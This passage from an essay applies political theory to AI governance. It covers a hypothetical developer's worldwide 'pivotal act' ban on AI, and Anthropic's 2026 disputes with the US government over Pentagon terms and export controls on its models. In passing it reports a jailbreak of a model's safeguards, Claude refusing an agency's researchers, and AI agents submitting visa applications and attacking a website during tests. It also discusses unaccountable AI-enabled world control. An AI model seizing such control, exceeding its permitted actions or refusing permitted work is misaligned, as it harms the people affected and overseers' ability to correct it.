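| Who decides when it ends? | The constitution, or whoever can revoke the appointment | The ruler, until a new constitution takes effect | Alder, unless someone else can switch the ban off | Alder, or nobody |

The modest version looks commissarial because its purpose is to save the existing order. Parliaments would still sit, and courts would still hear cases about everything except AI. But no one has appointed Alder, and unless Alder arranges otherwise, Alder decides when the danger has passed. That makes the act a sovereign dictatorship, like that of Schmitt's revolutionary party, and a ten-year limit on the ban doesn't change this if Alder can extend it.

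A government could make the missing appointment. Yudkowsky doubted that the owners or host governments of the big developers would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. He found it somewhat easier to imagine Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant replied that larger states would be strongly tempted to seize the AI and its makers from such a small country. Such a pact would make Alder a commissioner only for Singapore, which has no authority to suspend other countries' laws. If all the major powers commissioned the act together, it would be close to one of Critch's pivotal processes.

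History gives some reason to believe promises of this kind and more reason to doubt them. Sulla, whose dictatorship had no time limit, did resign, and George Washington returned his command to Congress in 1783 after the war with Britain. But France's revolutionary government suspended the democratic constitution of 1793 until peace could be established and, as Columbia College notes, never put it into effect. In 1799, Sieyès helped Napoleon to power. Oliver Lembcke and Florian Weber, who edited a collection of Sieyès's writings, say that he saw Napoleon as the guardian of the Revolution and underestimated his will to power.

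Congress had given Washington his command, so it was obvious who should get it back. Nobody has ever held the power to switch off AI development everywhere, so Alder would have no one to return it to. It could dismantle its machines, but every state would then regain the freedom it had before, including the freedom to build dangerous AI. Or it could transfer control to somebody, which would create a new world office whose holder Alder had chosen.

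The end date has a related problem. Alder acted because it believed that someone would otherwise kill everybody. If nobody has solved alignment after ten years, the same belief will give it a reason to stay, which a sincere Alder may find harder to resist than a cynical one. The French government could at least have recognised peace when it came, but nobody has agreed what evidence would show that it is safe to resume building AI.

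A few arrangements would make the promise more believable:

- Several rival states could each hold a key, and the ban would lapse unless most of them renewed it. Alder's silence would then end the ban instead of prolonging it.
- Outside engineers could check that the machines destroy only what Alder has said they destroy, and that they really stop without a renewal.
- Alder's executives could agree never to hold office in whatever body takes over, as Sieyès wanted for those who draft a constitution.

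Each of these arrangements requires other people's cooperation before the attack or their trust after it. If Alder shows its machines to several governments in advance, one of them may seize or destroy the machines. If it waits until afterwards, nobody can force it to keep its promises, because a developer that can defeat every army can also take back a key. The arrangements therefore work best when governments have already agreed to the act, but they are also less necessary then.

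### Enforcing indefinitely

If Alder enforces its ban with no planned end, it would clearly be a sovereign dictatorship, even if it never interfered in anything but AI. The ban would override every constitution on Earth, and Alder would have used constituent power on behalf of people who never gave it any.

One commenter suggested a way to avoid having a ruler. An AI could release machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate, and otherwise do almost nothing. No team would need to govern, and there would be no controls to capture. But nobody could repeal the ban either. Sieyès insisted that a nation is always free to change its constitution, but here no majority could ever do so, even if safe AI became possible and would cure most diseases. If Alder kept the means to lift the ban, people could at least try to persuade Alder to lift it.

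This leads to what Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a term he introduced in the 2000s for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom has argued that a singleton could be very good, since it could prevent arms races and other disasters caused by a lack of coordination, but that a bad one might be impossible to get rid of.

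Alder would be a singleton as soon as it could overrule every state, even if it used this ability only against AI projects. An "AI immune system" of the kind Critch described could come close too, if the participating states set up a common authority that none of them could defy. So the concept of a singleton doesn't help anyone choose between a pivotal act and a pivotal process, even someone who thinks humanity needs a singleton to survive. It leaves out how the authority came to power and whether the people under it can change it, which are the questions Sieyès and Arendt cared about.

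### In the name of humanity

Alder would claim to act for humanity, but humanity hasn't authorised it, and no existing body could do so on its behalf. The UN General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can give binding orders, but five countries have a veto and nobody elects it to speak for the world's people. For Sieyès, a nation begins with people who want to unite under one government, and there is little sign that the world's eight billion people do.

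Schmitt distrusted any appeal to humanity. In *The Concept of the Political* he adapted a phrase from the French socialist Proudhon, writing that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat, because anyone who fights in humanity's name treats his opponents as enemies of the human race. He also wrote that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". A hostile superintelligence would be such an enemy, so Yudkowsky's supporters could fairly say that Schmitt's reason no longer holds. But the hostile AI would not yet exist when Alder struck. Alder's targets would be other companies, whose staff also belong to humanity and mostly believe that they are helping it.

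Derrida argued in a 1976 lecture that founders nearly always have this difficulty. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence, he noted, signed for a people that didn't legally exist until they had signed. Enslaved people had no say, and many colonists wanted to stay British. A defender can ask why Alder should meet a standard that no state has met. Part of the answer, which comes from Arendt, is that colonial assemblies and conventions had sent the signers, however unfairly they had chosen them. The other part is that people who disliked the new republic could leave it, as thousands did by moving to Canada, but nobody could leave Alder's jurisdiction.

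The defenders' best answer is that survivors can consent afterwards. If Alder acts, people will be alive to debate whether Alder was right, to punish or forgive it, and to choose a better arrangement. If Alder waits for permission and an AI kills everyone, no one will be left to authorise a constitution. One defender said that once someone had ended the danger, humanity could take twenty years, or a hundred, to argue about whether the act had been proper. A doctor relies on similar reasoning when she operates on an unconscious patient without consent.

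This argument is serious, and it may be decisive for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. But a doctor's permission to act without consent ends when the patient wakes up, so the argument supports only the version in which Alder gives up control quickly. Humanity, unlike an unconscious patient, can also be asked now. Alder doesn't ask because it expects a refusal or a leak, and a doctor who operated secretly because she expected the patient to refuse would lose her licence.

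Survivors' consent would also be poor evidence that the act had been necessary. They would have survived even if Alder had been mistaken about the danger, and Alder would be the one telling them they had nearly died. France voted on Napoleon's constitution in the winter of 1799 to 1800, when it was already in force. The official result was about three million in favour and 1,562 against. The historian Claude Langlois later showed that the interior ministry had roughly doubled the number of votes in favour.

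The survivors' consent would be free only if Alder would switch off its machines after a no vote, even if it still believed that everyone would then die.

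## Who prevails when a company and a government disagree

A developer that could carry out a pivotal act would not need to obey any government. No developer was close to that in 2026, so companies and governments fought over safety with contracts, letters and lawsuits. Schmitt cared less about who claims the highest authority than about who gets their way in an actual conflict over public safety. Anthropic and the American government had two such conflicts that year, first when the government wanted the company to permit something and later when it wanted the company to stop something.

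### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

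In late February 2026 Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders first, to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. His other threat was to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The government never used the Act against Anthropic, but Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) notes that no American business had ever received that label before.

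Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. One statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth had no grounds for using it against Anthropic. The judge also found unlawful retaliation against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

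The other statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that statute by two votes to one. The majority did not require a hostile motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the procedures that the statute requires before an agency excludes a supplier. The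 dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November, but the supply chain risk label was still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once".

Neither side made the other give way. Anthropic kept its limits, and Hegseth excluded Claude from his department's contracts. If he had used the Defense Production Act, the courts would have had to decide whether the government can make a developer drop its limits, and nobody knows how they would have ruled.

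The courts had more say than Schmitt's theory would suggest, since a single judge cancelled one of the two designations. But the appeals court resolved ambiguities in the second statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. When judges defer this way, an official's view of the danger usually stands even though a court has reviewed it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that, after the ruling, agencies could use the statute against any American supplier whose restrictions get in their way.

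### The letter of 12 June

The second conflict began soon after the government had promised to leave AI developers alone. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

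Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

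On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. But The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the official letter, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

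American export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The government's earlier request had not worked, but Anthropic complied with the order, which was backed by the threat of prosecution, in less than five hours.

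### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, the "fix this code" request that Katie Moussouris reviewed. A bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick for the legal and technical basis of his order by 26 June. Neither had appeared when *The Captured Exception* came out shortly after that deadline.

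Without a published reason, people had to choose between several accounts:

- **The jailbreak was serious and Anthropic refused to act.** David Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he declined, as Tom's Hardware reports. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP.
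- **The jailbreak was trivial.** Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. It later denied that it had refused to fix anything.
- **Officials were worried about China.** Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports this explanation. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied having any.
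- **The White House wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson.** A source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and was overconfident. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with it.

More than one of these explanations could be true. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) treats Amazon's warning and fears about China and hacking as joint causes. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable launched, so Amazon's call may only have settled an argument already under way.

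The technical evidence favours Anthropic, because Amazon's demonstration showed little that an attacker could not already do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. These are Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted.

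This doesn't settle whether the order was reasonable when it was issued. Officials who hear from an investor in Anthropic that its model is unsafe, and then from Anthropic that it is fine, may sensibly ask for a pause while someone checks. They had much less reason to ban every foreigner and leave rival models alone, if those models could do the same thing. An administration official told Axios that the other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is true of Mythos, but not of what Amazon had shown Fable doing.

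The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems. It is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when users send questions to a model on its computers and get answers back. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech.

### Anthropic's own warnings as evidence against it

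Anthropic had said since April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The day after the letter, Sacks used this against the company. According to New Kerala (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could not credibly call a jailbreak that unlocked a cyberweapon "not serious". *The Captured Exception* quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic's own branding had made the legal case against it.

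Some critics of the government's action also blamed Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed the episode on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, said Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but called the order a significant escalation of political control.

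Sacks's argument is sound in principle. If safeguards are all that separate a public model from a weapon, a way around them is serious by the developer's own account. But his evidence is weak, because the bypass Amazon found does not seem to have exposed the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic had warned about the model without safeguards, and it never claimed that every gap in them would expose all of those abilities.

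Amodei had also asked for this kind of power. On 10 June, two days before the letter, he called for a government authority that could block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Anthropic replied that it had wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The distinction is real, and most of the rule-of-law standards that liberals apply to emergency powers support it. But a company that urges the government to treat its product as a national security matter cannot choose which official responds or how.

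In Schmitt's terms, Anthropic made both decisions in April, when it judged that Mythos was dangerous and chose to restrict it. In June the government accepted that judgment but imposed a different remedy. This might persuade other developers to keep their worries to themselves, though OpenAI still announced in September that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger.

### How the controls ended

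Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable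 models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

The order of 2 June made early access voluntary. Four weeks later, Anthropic had promised it as part of a settlement, under threat of renewed controls. The company described this as an extension of its existing work with the government, and some of it was, but it would be hard to call the new promises voluntary in the ordinary sense.

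Lutnick explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. That reason fits the account about China better than the account about the jailbreak. So the government's reasons were no clearer when it lifted the controls than when it imposed them.

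### A request, an accord and a task force

In late June, without sending another letter, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". *The Captured Exception* mentions reports that officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one, but describes the sourcing as thin.

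On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic had turned down a similar request. OpenAI had seen what followed, but it may also have agreed that caution was wise. A person quoted by Axios on 13 June had predicted that the letter would create a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. One case of compliance is consistent with that prediction but doesn't prove it.

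The White House Accord of 29 September set the same terms for every signatory, unlike the letter and the request to OpenAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the leaders of six technology companies signed it with Trump, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

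Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The group has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. Hegseth is a member and Sacks is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Both are among Anthropic's main opponents.

The group adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control and accountability for the models. The charter reportedly proposed considering whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and hacking incidents.

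Clayton said on 17 October that the public wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and repair their systems. Clayton said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But his group could rely only on a voluntary accord and the powers its member agencies already held. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the group lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

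The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence task force in early November. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that it is supposed to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. By early December, neither body was known to have stopped a release.

### What each side could do

The June letter showed that the American government can cut off the whole world's access to a model in an evening, but it depended on companies for both the warning and the shutdown. Officials learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, and Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials before the shutdown. Anthropic withdrew access, since officials could not themselves turn off models running on computers that belonged to Anthropic and its cloud providers.

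This dependence limits the government less than it seems to. Police depend on witnesses too, and most people obey a court order without an officer present. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have prosecuted its executives and taken action against the cloud companies that ran the models. But relying on tips affects which dangers the government hears about. A company has little reason to tell the White House about a flaw in its own model, but its rivals have a strong reason to. Of the six informants, only Amazon has been named, and it was an unusual one because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the ban.

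The government did not try to order a release in 2026, and the law gives it much less help in doing so. The Defense Production Act could plausibly make a developer sell the military something it already sells to others. Making a company publish a model it considers dangerous would go much further, and making it train a model it has decided not to train would go further still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over a developer would have to get around that ruling.

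How easily a government could override a developer depends on what the developer has withheld. A finished model is a large file, so the government could seize a copy and run it with fairly few experts. If the company has paused training, there is no finished model to seize, and officials would need the cooperation of skilled engineers, who can resign. A pause is therefore the hardest of the three decisions for a government to reverse, even though it is the mildest.

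A powerful American model reaches the public only if its developer wants to release it and the government doesn't object. Neither has shown that it can force a release. A developer can block only its own model, while the government can block anyone's. By Schmitt's test, the government has the better claim to decide in an emergency, at least when the remedy is to stop something. The democratic argument for public authority supports giving the government that power, but not the secrecy with which it used that power.

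### Other countries

Other governments had almost no influence over the June decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But the letter covered every foreign national, so under its terms the British testers would have needed American permission to use the model. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The controls stayed in place for almost two more weeks.

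Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that the administration's approach was volatile and undermined global safety and governance.

Foreign governments have mostly the same kind of leverage as Washington, but less of it. The European Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to fine a company or make it withdraw a model from Europe, but no foreign authority could make Lutnick restore access. Foreign customers can switch to other models. *The Captured Exception* reports that a Chinese company launched a downloadable model the day after the letter and presented the American ban as its opportunity. On one large platform that routes requests to different models, Chinese models had already grown from barely one percent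 of traffic in late 2024 to about half by spring 2026.

An American official cannot switch off a model that a hospital in Seoul has downloaded to its own computers. Every sudden ban gives foreign customers another reason to want a model they can download, so the power to stop American models may shrink as the government uses it. That power would shrink more slowly if American models stayed far ahead, because customers would accept the risk of losing access.

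### Rule by individual command

*The Captured Exception* argues that the order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June are connected, because by refusing to write a general rule, the state kept its freedom to decide each case by name. The essay compares this to British rule over the princely states of India, which ran their own affairs while Britain reserved an undefined right to intervene. It appeared while the models were still off, and it argued that switching them back on would change nothing, because officials who restore access at their discretion are granting a pardon, not admitting a mistake.

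The way the controls ended supports that argument. Lutnick restored access by another letter, published no finding on whether he had been right, and kept the power to act again. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic negotiated over the export controls and had its models back in 18 days. It went to court over the Pentagon's label, and that litigation was still going on more than eight months after Hegseth's designation. A company that loses customers every day will usually negotiate, so judges may never rule on such letters even where they could.

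But the essay overstates the importance of the June letter. Commerce officials have long used individual letters to restrict exports by chip companies, under powers that Congress granted and can take back. The essay argues that nobody had used these powers against a commercial AI model before, and that no published rule explained how they would apply to one. The letter therefore stretched the law, and perhaps broke it, but it fell well short of Schmitt's exception, in which someone suspends the legal order as a whole.

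Events after June also fit the essay poorly. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the company said that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the state now governed AI by personal command, both were obvious occasions for one, but no letter to OpenAI is known. OpenAI paused its own training, and the government's next large step was an accord with six companies.

A defender of the essay could argue that no letter was necessary because the companies had learned to ask first, and the GPT-5.6 episode suggests this may be right. But by that reasoning, either outcome supports the essay, since a letter shows rule by command and the lack of one shows that the companies are afraid. To tell fear from ordinary agreement, outsiders would have to know what officials and companies say to each other before a launch.

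The public will probably know less about who prevails in such disagreements than it did in June, when the government objected after millions of people had started using Fable and the dispute was visible to everyone. Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models. If officials object to the next one before its release, the company may quietly delay it, and nobody outside will know that there was a dispute or who won.
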